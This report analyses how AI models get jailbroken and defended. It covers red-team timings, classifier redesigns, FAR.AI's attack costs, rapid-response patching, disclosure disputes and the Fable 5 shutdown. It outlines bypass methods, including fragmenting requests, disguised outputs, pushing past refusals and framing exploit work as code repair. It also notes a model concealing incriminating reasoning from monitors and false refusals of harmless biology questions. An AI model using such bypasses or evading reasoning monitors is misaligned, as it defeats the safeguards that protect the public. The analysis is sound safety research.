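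### Exploits that nobody sees

Once a developer has fixed the exploits its testers found, users can find only the ones the testers missed. This selection effect makes even good testing look bad. Suppose two chatbots each start with 100 weaknesses. One developer finds and fixes 90 before release, and the other finds and fixes 10. Users then find the remaining 10 in the first chatbot and the remaining 90 in the second. The headlines about both would be much the same, because in both cases users broke a new model with a jailbreak its testers had missed.

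Developers sometimes mention what they fixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, before release, the company's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits, and that the company added safeguards against them. OpenAI doesn't say how many it found, so outsiders can't work out what share of the total it caught. They also can't work out what share of problem *Magic* cards Play Design stopped, for the same reason.

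The selection effect is a reason to distrust anecdotes about failed testing, but it isn't evidence that investment works. Getting that evidence requires attacking several models with a similar level of skill and comparing how hard each was to break. The AI Security Institute and FAR.AI have both done this.

### How long experts need

The AI Security Institute measured how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak in different systems. It made four comparisons:

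| What differed | Weaker case | Stronger case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release date (two models, six months apart) | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Developer (two recent models) | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Subject (the same model) | 10 minutes for other harmful requests | About 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Access | 20 minutes for a model anyone can download | About 5 hours for one the company runs itself |

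Both times in the first comparison are for requests about biological misuse. The experts broke the older model with an already public attack that worked on 98% of the requests. They had to invent an attack for the newer model, and it worked on 89%. They found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested.

Differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in models' robustness in a public contest that the institute had run with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. The institute compared how often attacks succeeded on each model with the model's score on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and found an R² of 0.097. This is evidence against the rival explanation that newer models are more robust because they are smarter. Davies recalls that people in the field once expected models to become hard to fool when they understood their situation well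 enough.

The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources companies put into them. It gives no spending figures, so this conclusion rests on its experience working with the companies. The weak correlation between capability and safeguard strength only shows that capability isn't the main cause.

The comparison within a single model is more convincing. The model's general intelligence was the same in both cases, yet biology took about 30 times as long. Davies puts this down to companies' dedicated work on a narrow set of requests.

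Davies also thinks this explains why outsiders get a confusing picture. A company reports that its new model is robust, and people immediately post toxic answers from it online. Both can be true if the company mostly tested biology and the users tried something else. The testers may then have missed little in the areas they were trying to protect.

All these times come from one team, and Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". But the team got better at attacking models over the same period, so the defences probably improved more than the rise from ten minutes to seven hours suggests.

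### Two generations of classifiers

Anthropic's 2025 system for defending against jailbreaks, Constitutional Classifiers, checked the user's message and the model's answer separately. Anthropic reported that the system added 23% to the computing needed to run the model.

Red-teamers later found two weaknesses in this design. They could split a harmful request into pieces and scatter them through harmless material, which got it past the first classifier. They could also have the model answer in disguised terms that made sense only alongside the question, which the second classifier did not receive. These attacks often made the model less useful. Claude Opus 4's score on the GPQA questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack that combined both methods, and to 32% under another.

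In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, Anthropic describes how it built a replacement in three steps:

1. It replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the question while the model is still writing. This makes disguised answers easier to recognise, but it cost 50% more than the pair.
2. It put a cheaper classifier in front, which screens everything and passes only suspicious conversations to the expensive one. The cheap classifier can afford many false alarms because it never refuses anyone.
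3. It replaced the cheap classifier with a "probe", a simple formula that reads the model's internal activity. The model produces this activity anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing to run. It passes on about 5.5% of conversations, and the system then combines the probe's score with the classifier's.

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack each version. The company counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions about weapons in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

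| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Computing cost (pair = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the final version. The one high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions.

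The fall in cost is large, but the gain in robustness is less certain because so few jailbreaks were found. If the final version had been as weak as the original pair, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The fall in refusals is also smaller than it first appears. Anthropic compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% it reported in 2025, but the pair of classifiers in its later comparison refused only 0.073%.

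Anthropic mentions in a footnote that attackers more expert than the paid volunteers, working outside the bounty programme, did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version. They needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

Even so, the results support the investment view in a way that the institute's times don't. Anthropic's first system was expensive enough that a competitor could use the expense as an excuse not to copy it. Another year of work removed most of that expense, and the method is public.

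### A price for each model

Timm and colleagues compared developers directly in FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, whose main results appear above. Each attack used one of 23 core strategies for presenting the harmful request, such as making it part of a document that needs completing. An attack could also include any of 21 supporting techniques, such as a persona or a false claim of authority, along with at most one of 17 disguises and one of six follow-up messages. A program drew 1,000 attacks at random from the more than 100 million possible combinations.

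Testing every attack on every request would have taken too many resources, so the researchers tested in stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests in each domain. If it worked on at least half of them, they tried it on 24 new ones. If it again worked on at least half, they tried it on the domain's full set of 72, where it had to reach the 75% mark.

The $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro are averages. The researchers divided what they spent on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. Someone who wants only one jailbreak might pay more, because many of those found were variations on the same idea and confirming that a jailbreak is reliable costs money. Allowing for this, Timm and colleagues put the price at $102 to $206 for Grok, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini.

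The estimated price depends heavily on the method. For Grok's hacking domain, FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a price of $24, while the more careful estimate is $206. Both figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They are useful for ranking models but shouldn't be taken as market prices.

These prices exclude biology because the random search found no universal biological jailbreak for any of the four models, including Grok and Gemini. Google and SpaceXAI had evidently protected biology against these attacks while leaving chemistry, explosives and hacking open to them. The number of users and the attacker's second move don't easily explain this difference, since FAR.AI used the same attacks in every domain.

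The experienced red-teamer's 500 combinations broke Grok and Gemini far more often than the random search did, but both had the most success in the same domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The red-teamer therefore mostly made better use of weaknesses that a program could already find.

The announcement concludes that security "is a choice, not a limit of technology", because every weakness FAR.AI found belongs to a class of attack that other developers already defend against. Timm and colleagues credit the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement.

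Some companies may have known about their weaknesses and not fixed them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. But in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave describes reporting similar universal jailbreaks to different developers. One treated the problem as its highest priority. Another replied that it was "not on our roadmap", so more testing wouldn't have helped that company.

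### What "none found" means

FAR.AI estimates that an attacker using its method would need to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists. The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations without a success, which by the rule of three puts the upper limit on the success rate at about 3 in 1,000, and they calculated the cost of searching for something that rare. If they had tried 10,000 combinations and still found nothing, the cost estimate would have been about ten times as high, even though the models would have been no safer.

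The program that scored the answers missed about a quarter of the real jailbreaks in a sample that people checked, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. But it is unlikely to have missed many successes, because when people checked 200 randomly chosen attempts on two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, they found no successful jailbreaks.

FAR.AI also found nothing for GPT-5.5, although Davies's team had broken it in about six hours. The two results are compatible because the team changes its approach after each failure, while FAR.AI's program sent at most a scripted follow-up message. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the team testing another model, whose name the reporters withheld. When the model refused to help make a lethal mixture, the team used its own program to send thousands of further prompts until it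 complied.

Timm and colleagues left out this kind of attack because it requires a separate search against each model, which would have been too expensive to repeat across their whole test. They acknowledge that it can be especially effective against the best-defended models.

The $14,000 is therefore a poor guide to what an expert would need. Six hours of a specialist's time would normally cost much less. Gleave thinks a determined expert would take weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models, which is hard to reconcile with the institute's results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The institute's inside access probably explains part of the difference.

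### GPT-6 Astra and its smaller relatives

OpenAI's tests of the GPT-6 models suggest that investment is still paying off. The company gave each model a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, with the surrounding classifiers turned off, and recorded how often the model refused to give unsafe help:

| Subject of the request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
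| Biology (severe) | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence (severe) | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Hacking | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol comes partly from how OpenAI chose the prompts. It instructed other AI models to write prompts that would break earlier versions of GPT, so those versions were likely to score badly. The newer models' scores are more informative, because half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used in training.

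GPT-6 Luna is the cheapest of the three new models, but it refused more of the hacking jailbreaks than GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI released with it on 22 September. That fits the institute's finding that robustness comes mainly from something other than capability. However, OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse even legitimate requests.

Outside testing supports the same conclusion. Gray Swan tried 1,810 prompt injections from its contests on Astra. Given 15 attempts in each scenario, attackers would succeed an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These attacks already existed, so the result is weaker evidence about attackers who adapt their methods to Astra.

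Four private red-teaming firms had inside access similar to what OpenAI gave testers of GPT-5.6, and they had the chance to adapt. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's standard of getting past its policies without making the model much less capable.

OpenAI counted about 200,000 hours of processor time in one part of its automated search for jailbreaks in Astra, compared with over 700,000 for GPT-5.6. Hours of testing are a poor measure of investment, because the Astra figure is incomplete and OpenAI says its attacking programs have become more efficient.

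### Where more money helps less

Stronger safeguards for Astra came with more false refusals. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, found that the safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it thought they should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But they also blocked 4.7% of harmless biology requests, up from 1%. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections, and warned users to expect more friction than it ultimately wanted.

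Caution has greater drawbacks in some subjects than in others. Gleave says that biology has a relatively clear boundary between harmless and dangerous questions, so a company can block a wide range of questions related to the dangerous ones. Even in biology, this leads to odd mistakes. Gleave once asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented and was passed to a less capable model. In computer security, a program that hides an intruder inside an operating system is technically similar to an ordinary driver, the software that lets a computer use its hardware. Blocking everything similar to such a program would annoy programmers, who bring in much of the companies' revenue.

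The gap between five hours for biology and ten minutes for other subjects therefore exists partly because companies worked on biology first, in part due to voluntary commitments, and partly because biology was easier to protect. This weakens but doesn't refute the claim that security is simply a choice, since Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also withstood FAR.AI's attempts to get help with hacking.

Investment has achieved the least for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A user can cheaply train such a model to stop refusing requests and run it without any classifiers. Gleave says FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one.

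Developers could instead remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The AI Security Institute calls the evidence for this approach early. Gleave is more optimistic, but says companies are reluctant to experiment with the most expensive stage of development. A small-scale test would cost FAR.AI about $100,000.

In December 2025, the institute estimated that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, an ability that a company guards carefully today will probably be available without reliable safeguards within a year. The institute argues that strong safeguards are still worth having, because the delay gives defenders time to prepare.

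A safeguard can also become less effective as models change. Gleave's first choice is a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning, because a jailbroken model tends to reveal what it is about to do there. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating. Developers who rely on such monitors may have to spend more just to keep the same protection.

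Even a large increase in difficulty does not guarantee that a popular model will get through its first day without being jailbroken. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes an average of 100 hours of skilled searching to find. If 50 skilled people each spend two hours on a new model on launch day, and they search independently, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of them finds it. To bring that down to 5%, the developer would have to make the search take about 20 times as long. More users make a discovery more likely, so a developer with more users has to invest more to get the same result.

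Gleave has researched attacks like these for a decade and for most of that time doubted that anyone would solve the problem. Gleave nevertheless thinks defenders now have the advantage in one important case, where an attacker needs detailed help with something harmful over many exchanges. The attacker has to convey the harmful goal to the model and keep it cooperating for thousands of words, and any of several monitors can detect the attempt. Gleave runs an organisation that sells nothing to the public but depends on interest in safeguards, so it is not surprising that Gleave concludes they work, but the conclusion carries more weight because it contradicts what Gleave had argued for years.

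## The view that release is itself a stage of testing

Even a developer that spends heavily on testing has to expect some user to find a jailbreak soon after release. Some people in the industry accept this and treat release as another stage of testing. They think testers remove the faults they can think of, the public finds others, and each repair makes the product safer.

### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

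OpenAI calls its version of this policy "iterative deployment". It releases a series of increasingly capable models and uses what people do with each one to make the next one safer. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) explains that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". The company had worked on GPT-4's safety for more than six months before releasing it, but didn't believe that research and testing could predict every way people would abuse it. Because customers use the models through OpenAI's own services, the company can watch for misuse and respond to what people do, "not just theories about what misuse might look like".

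OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* also argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The company used to imagine artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, as a single leap from toy problems to world-changing systems. Developers could only practise for such a leap, so OpenAI treated its early models with great caution, including GPT-2, which it didn't release at first. It now expects a series of smaller steps, and believes that each released model teaches it how to make the next one safe.

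This view has considerable merit, because a weakness exists whether or not the public has found it. If a developer kept its models private for years, users would eventually discover the weaknesses all at once, in a much more capable system. When Kevin Liu got Bing Chat to print its instructions in 2023, the chatbot could do little except search and talk, so Microsoft learned that users could get a model to disregard its instructions when little harm could result. The same discovery in a model that could read email and spend money would have been much more harmful. Many of the people who find exploits early also publish them, which lets the developer learn of them.

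OpenAI makes money by releasing models, so it has an obvious reason to favor this argument. The argument also depends on each model being a small enough step from the last for the lessons to carry over, and OpenAI concedes that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has judged able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Experience with weaker models can't have taught the company everything about how people will misuse that ability.

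### From a report to a repair

Release makes a product safer only if the developer acts on what users find. There are five steps, and the process can fail at any of them:

1. Somebody reports the exploit, or the developer's own monitoring picks it up.
2. Staff reproduce the exploit, to check that it is real and find its cause. CCP's testers closed an early report of the *EVE Online* starbase exploit because they couldn't do this. The randomness of language models makes it harder. By the rule of three, testers need about 300 attempts to be fairly sure of seeing a jailbreak that works once in 100.
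3. They patch the product. A game studio changes the program. A model developer can retrain the model, update a classifier, which is usually quicker, or close the attacker's account.
4. They add the exploit to their regression tests, a collection of old faults that they look for in every new version. OpenAI does this with old jailbreaks.
5. They test the patched product again, both for ways round the patch and for harmless uses that no longer work. *Zelda* players had a new way to duplicate items two days after Nintendo removed the old ones, so developers often have to go through the list more than once.

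### How far one example goes

Since users can reword a jailbreak in minutes, a useful patch has to block similar jailbreaks too. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a developer could do this after seeing only one example of each kind of attack.

The researchers used six known kinds of jailbreak, including gradual escalation, requests written in code, and long prompts full of examples of a model misbehaving. They tested these on GPT-4o and two smaller models, each with a classifier that checked the user's input. They took one successful jailbreak of each kind and had another language model write 1,000 imitations of it, aimed at other harmful requests. Of the five defences they built from these imitations, the best retrained the classifier on the imitations and harmless conversations.

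This cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240, so about four of every 1,000 attacks that used to work still did. For variants the classifier hadn't seen, such as requests in a different code, the success rate fell by a factor of more than 15, which left about 64 in 1,000.

Most of the benefit came from the imitations. Without them, the retrained classifier let through about 12% of the attacks, compared with 1.3% with the full 1,000 of each kind. Using a more capable model to write them helped less. The classifier refused only slightly more harmless messages than before, but this may be partly because Peng and colleagues trained it on harmless conversations from the same collection they used for the test.

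Peng and colleagues chose the variants in advance, so nobody studied the patched classifier to find a way around it. They warn that attackers who knew how the method worked might tailor attacks to it.

Later results suggest that patches hold up less well against people who can adapt their attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested three defences that relied on training with known attacks, and their adaptive attacks beat all three. The AI Security Institute also found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 after each round of repairs.

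OpenAI has since added a form of rapid response that targets users rather than prompts. It trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make the model more cautious about a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. This doesn't require OpenAI to recognise the attacker's next jailbreak, though an attacker can presumably try again from a new account.

### Whether exploits run out

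Each repair leaves fewer weaknesses for the next attacker if a product has a limited number of them, but repairs make almost no difference to a program with a million bugs, like the one in Anderson's example. Rescorla argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* that the evidence on ordinary software couldn't rule out the second possibility. People might keep finding weaknesses in a program at the same rate for years, in which case finding and patching them would do little for its quality.

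Ozment and Schechter answered in 2006 with *Milk or Wine*, a study of the free operating system OpenBSD, whose developers had long put security first. They started with the version of May 1998 and followed the system for 7.5 years, through 15 versions. For each of 140 reported weaknesses, they searched the old source code to find when the weakness first appeared.

Ozment and Schechter found that 87 of the 140 weaknesses, or 62%, had been there from the start. People reported 59 of those 87 in the first four years and 28 in the remaining three and a half, so the rate fell from about 15 a year to eight. There was strong statistical evidence that the decline was real, but it was slow, since half of the original weaknesses survived for at least 2.6 years.

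The study has two main limits. Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure how hard people were looking for weaknesses, so part of the decline could reflect a loss of interest. OpenBSD is also a favourable case, and Rescorla had found no convincing decline in three of the four systems he examined. But Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, and found that both had become more secure. They also found that today's programmers don't necessarily write more secure code, so new features can keep adding weaknesses while old weaknesses disappear.

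People often find weaknesses in software more slowly just after release than they do later, even though the easy ones are still there at first. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) collected release dates for 700 versions of 38 popular programs and measured how long each version lasted before someone published its first exploitable weakness. The median was 110 days. In 62% of the versions, this wait was longer than the wait between the first weakness and the second. They called the quiet period after release a honeymoon.

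If people found weaknesses at random and at a steady rate, the first wait would be the longer one half the time. If they found the easy ones first, that would happen less than half the time. So 62% is surprising, although the yearly figures ranged from 49% to 71%, and in two years there was essentially no honeymoon.

Clark and colleagues attribute the honeymoon to the time attackers need to get to know a program. Versions that reused a lot of old code had shorter honeymoons, which makes sense if attackers already knew that code.

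### Why a new model may reset the count

Chatbots seem to get no honeymoon period between release and the first successful attack. Several groups claimed to have broken GPT-5 within a day. Familiarity would explain this too, because a new chatbot accepts the same ordinary language as the last one, and attackers already have years of practice. Eleven jailbreaks from 0DIN's existing catalogue worked on Claude Fable 5 on its first day.

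Weaknesses in chatbots may not run out as they did in OpenBSD. At least 61% of the code in the last version that Ozment and Schechter studied hadn't changed since 1998, so repairs to that code stayed useful for years. A developer that trains a new model from scratch can't copy repairs from the old one, because the new model has its own weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. The new model may also have new abilities that attackers can exploit, as happened when GPT-4 learned to read encodings that GPT-3.5 mostly couldn't.

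The developer keeps its classifiers, its staff's experience and its collection of old jailbreaks, so the count doesn't go back to zero. Grok 4.5's resistance to its predecessor's biological jailbreaks suggests this. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only eight weeks after GPT-5.6. If people found weaknesses in GPT-5.6 at the pace they found them in OpenBSD, they would have found very few of them by then. People find jailbreaks much faster than that, but many of them move on to each new model and probably leave the old one's obscure weaknesses undiscovered.

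### Harm before the repair

A patch can't undo what people did with an exploit before the patch arrived. Suppose 100 people a day use an exploit and the developer takes two weeks to fix it. Those 1,400 uses hardly matter if people are duplicating diamonds in a video game. But if one use in a thousand leads to a death, the developer should expect one or two deaths before the patch.

Peng and colleagues likewise expect rapid response to work best when each failure does little damage, or when an attacker needs many exchanges, which gives the developer time to notice. It also helps if people try a new jailbreak on something minor, such as swearing, before anyone uses it for something dangerous. They think rapid response may not be enough by itself when a single answer could cause great harm.

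Publishing a model's weights removes most of the benefit of treating release as a stage of testing, because a patch reaches only those who choose to install it. Testing before release is therefore the developer's last chance to change the model for everyone. What users discover can still improve the developer's next model. OpenAI thinks developers deciding whether to share weights should consider how a malicious person could modify the model.

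### The dispute over reporting jailbreaks

If one example can help a developer block a whole class of attacks, ignoring a report is a considerable waste. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complained in August 2026 that developers ignore or discourage many reports.

They tried the two reporting tools that Google recommends in place of a disclosure programme, a thumbs-down button with a label for unsafe answers and a form for reporting illegal content. Neither lets a researcher explain how a jailbreak works, and Google doesn't promise to act on reports made through either. Researchers also take a legal risk, because looking for harmful answers breaks the developers' usage rules, and companies' protections for people who report ordinary security flaws may not cover jailbreaks.

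Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some of the silence is deliberate. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could help someone who sues the developer prove negligence. Companies also advertise that their models withstood red teaming, which gives them a reason to play down jailbreaks. They mostly grade reports themselves, by criteria they don't publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave base their suspicion on these incentives and offer no direct evidence that a company has suppressed a report because of them.

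Bug bounties address part of the problem by paying people to find flaws. In April 2026, OpenAI opened applications for one on GPT-5.5's biology safeguards, with a top reward of $25,000, according to Developments Today's *A bug bounty aimed at biology risk* (2026). To win it, a participant had to be the first to find a single prompt that got answers to all five of OpenAI's test questions, starting from a fresh conversation and without setting off the moderation system. The bounty covered only the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. An attack that builds up over many messages apparently wouldn't qualify, although attackers use this method.

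The main disagreement is over secrecy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that developers have good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret until they have fixed it, but they object to secrecy agreements that never expire. Such an agreement may also stop a researcher from warning another company whose model has the same weakness. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign one for "the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Anthropic's more open programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 shows that a developer can do without such an agreement, at least in that field.

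Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI companies to copy an arrangement the software industry has had since 1988. An independent centre, CERT/CC, takes reports of security flaws, coordinates repairs among all the affected companies, and publishes the details afterwards. A similar body for AI could grade jailbreaks by one public standard and publish how long each developer took to fix them. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, but it will help only if developers choose to respond.

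### Releasing in stages

Staged release is a compromise between testing in private and testing on everyone. The developer gives a small or vetted group access first and widens access as it finds and fixes problems.

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but kept models of that class from the public, partly because it considered Mythos too good at getting past computer defences, as Fortune (2026) reported. It released Fable 5, a public version, in June. The week before, President Trump had signed an executive order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

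OpenAI moved faster with GPT-6 Astra in September. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company reserved the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the early access was meant to let businesses deal with their own weaknesses.

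A small first stage is good at limiting harm but not at finding rare exploits. A million users would almost certainly find an exploit that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of discovering. With 1,000 vetted partners, the chance that any of them would find it is about 1%, and probably lower, because a bank testing its own software has little reason to jailbreak the model. The partners are more useful as defenders, who can repair their systems before attackers get the model.

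OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to fix their own weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause will last until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, which it had found were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The passage containing that statement, quoted in Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, gives no end date for the pause.

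Several news reports conflated this with a separate decision in the same essay, to delay the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the delay is for improving security and the model's alignment, and that no particular incident prompted it.

Anthropic has also begun to give its employees access to models in stages. Amodei wrote that the company had limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Outside evaluators from organisations such as METR and SecureBio now have access similar to an employee's.

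The pause is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the view that users are the best testers, since waiting delays their discoveries. It fits a more careful version, because Anthropic still learns from attacks on the models it has already released but isn't willing to rely on patches after release to make up for classifiers it already knows are too weak.

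## How much harm the exploits make possible, and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic chose to pause its releases in November 2026. It had much less choice in June, when an order from the US government led it to shut down Claude Fable 5 three days after release. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak that officials considered a threat to national security. Anthropic thought the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

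Almost everyone agrees that users will find exploits in new models, but people disagree about how much this matters. Some point out that most jailbreaks produce swearing, or chemistry that is already in libraries. Others reply that past jailbreaks are a poor guide to future harm because each new model can do more than the last. Both sides can accept that the harm depends on what a jailbreak lets an attacker do that they couldn't do otherwise, which was the main issue in the dispute over Claude Fable 5.

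### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The underlying model can find unknown weaknesses in software and combine them into a complete attack, so the company relied on safeguards to keep that ability from the public. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), testers from the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had warned at launch that people would find narrow ones.

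Two days later, Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken the model and obtained code for exploiting software, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Faces Jailbreak Claims and Security Concerns*. Schneier's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) also treated the restriction on cyberattacks as bypassed. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models, and that the separate classifiers still worked. The company reviewed recent use of Fable 5 and found no sign that anyone had got dangerous material past the classifiers. Such a review can miss misuse that the company doesn't recognise, but Pliny's claim remains unproved because the public evidence was mostly screenshots.

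Amazon's researchers got a clearer result. Fable 5 refused to review code but agreed to fix it. The code came from open-source programs with known weaknesses and from new programs in which the researchers had planted weaknesses. They used a series of manual steps to turn the model's output into scripts for testing the repairs. In one case the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit a weakness.

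Amazon reported this to Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day, adding that other companies' models were a concern too. At least five other companies also called senior officials about Fable 5, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

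There are conflicting accounts of the next day. An administration official told Axios that the government had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within 90 minutes, and was given no details of the threat. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

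The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls to bar foreign nationals, wherever they were, from accessing either model without government approval. US export rules can treat giving a technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. The government had never used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide use.

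### Whether the finding was dangerous

The order didn't describe the threat in detail, but the government had a reasonable argument, part of which the Center for AI Safety set out. Anthropic had decided that the model was too dangerous to release without safeguards. If people could easily get round the safeguards, by the company's own reasoning Fable 5 was dangerous too. Amazon had got round one safeguard by changing how it described the task. An official told Axios that other models on the market didn't pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. On this reasoning, a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards could matter more than a large gap in a weaker model's. A source familiar with the government's thinking also complained that Anthropic had dismissed the finding instead of pausing access and investigating.

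The news site Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of having already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence supported the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it. A suspicion from unnamed sources adds little to the case for the order, though confirmed use by a hostile group would have strengthened that case considerably.

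Anthropic responded by running the same tests on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, found the same weaknesses that Fable 5 had found. All eight other models Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of these weaknesses. An attacker could therefore have got this help from other models, which Anthropic said gave it without a jailbreak.

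This is good evidence about the weaknesses in Amazon's report, but those were easy to find. A task that Haiku 4.5 can do is a poor test of whether a jailbreak unlocks abilities that only Fable 5 has. Researchers would need to try the same technique on code with weaknesses that other models can't find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Fable 5, but its account of the episode doesn't describe such a test.

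Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she described the requests as the ordinary work of people who defend software, who need to repair a flaw, understand why the repair matters and check that it works. She thought nobody could block such requests without making the model worse at defence. She had previously helped to renegotiate an international agreement whose 2013 export controls on "intrusion software" accidentally covered people who report weaknesses or respond to attacks.

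Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, objected that a model has to find a weakness before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to learn where the weaknesses are. Anthropic itself says that attackers can sometimes build an exploit by studying a repair. The requests may therefore have been ordinary, as Moussouris says, even if attackers would want the answers, as the government says.

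About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris, who signed it, said the other signatories hadn't read Amazon's paper, but their main argument didn't depend on it. They wrote that models like Mythos were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". This helped Anthropic's case but contradicted the company's claim that Mythos 5 does both better than any other model.

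The severity of the government's response is also a poor measure of how serious the jailbreak was. Officials had already lost some trust in Anthropic because it had given more organisations access to Mythos. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic was also in court with the government in a separate dispute over military use of its models, although Sacks denied any connection.

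### The repair and the safety margin

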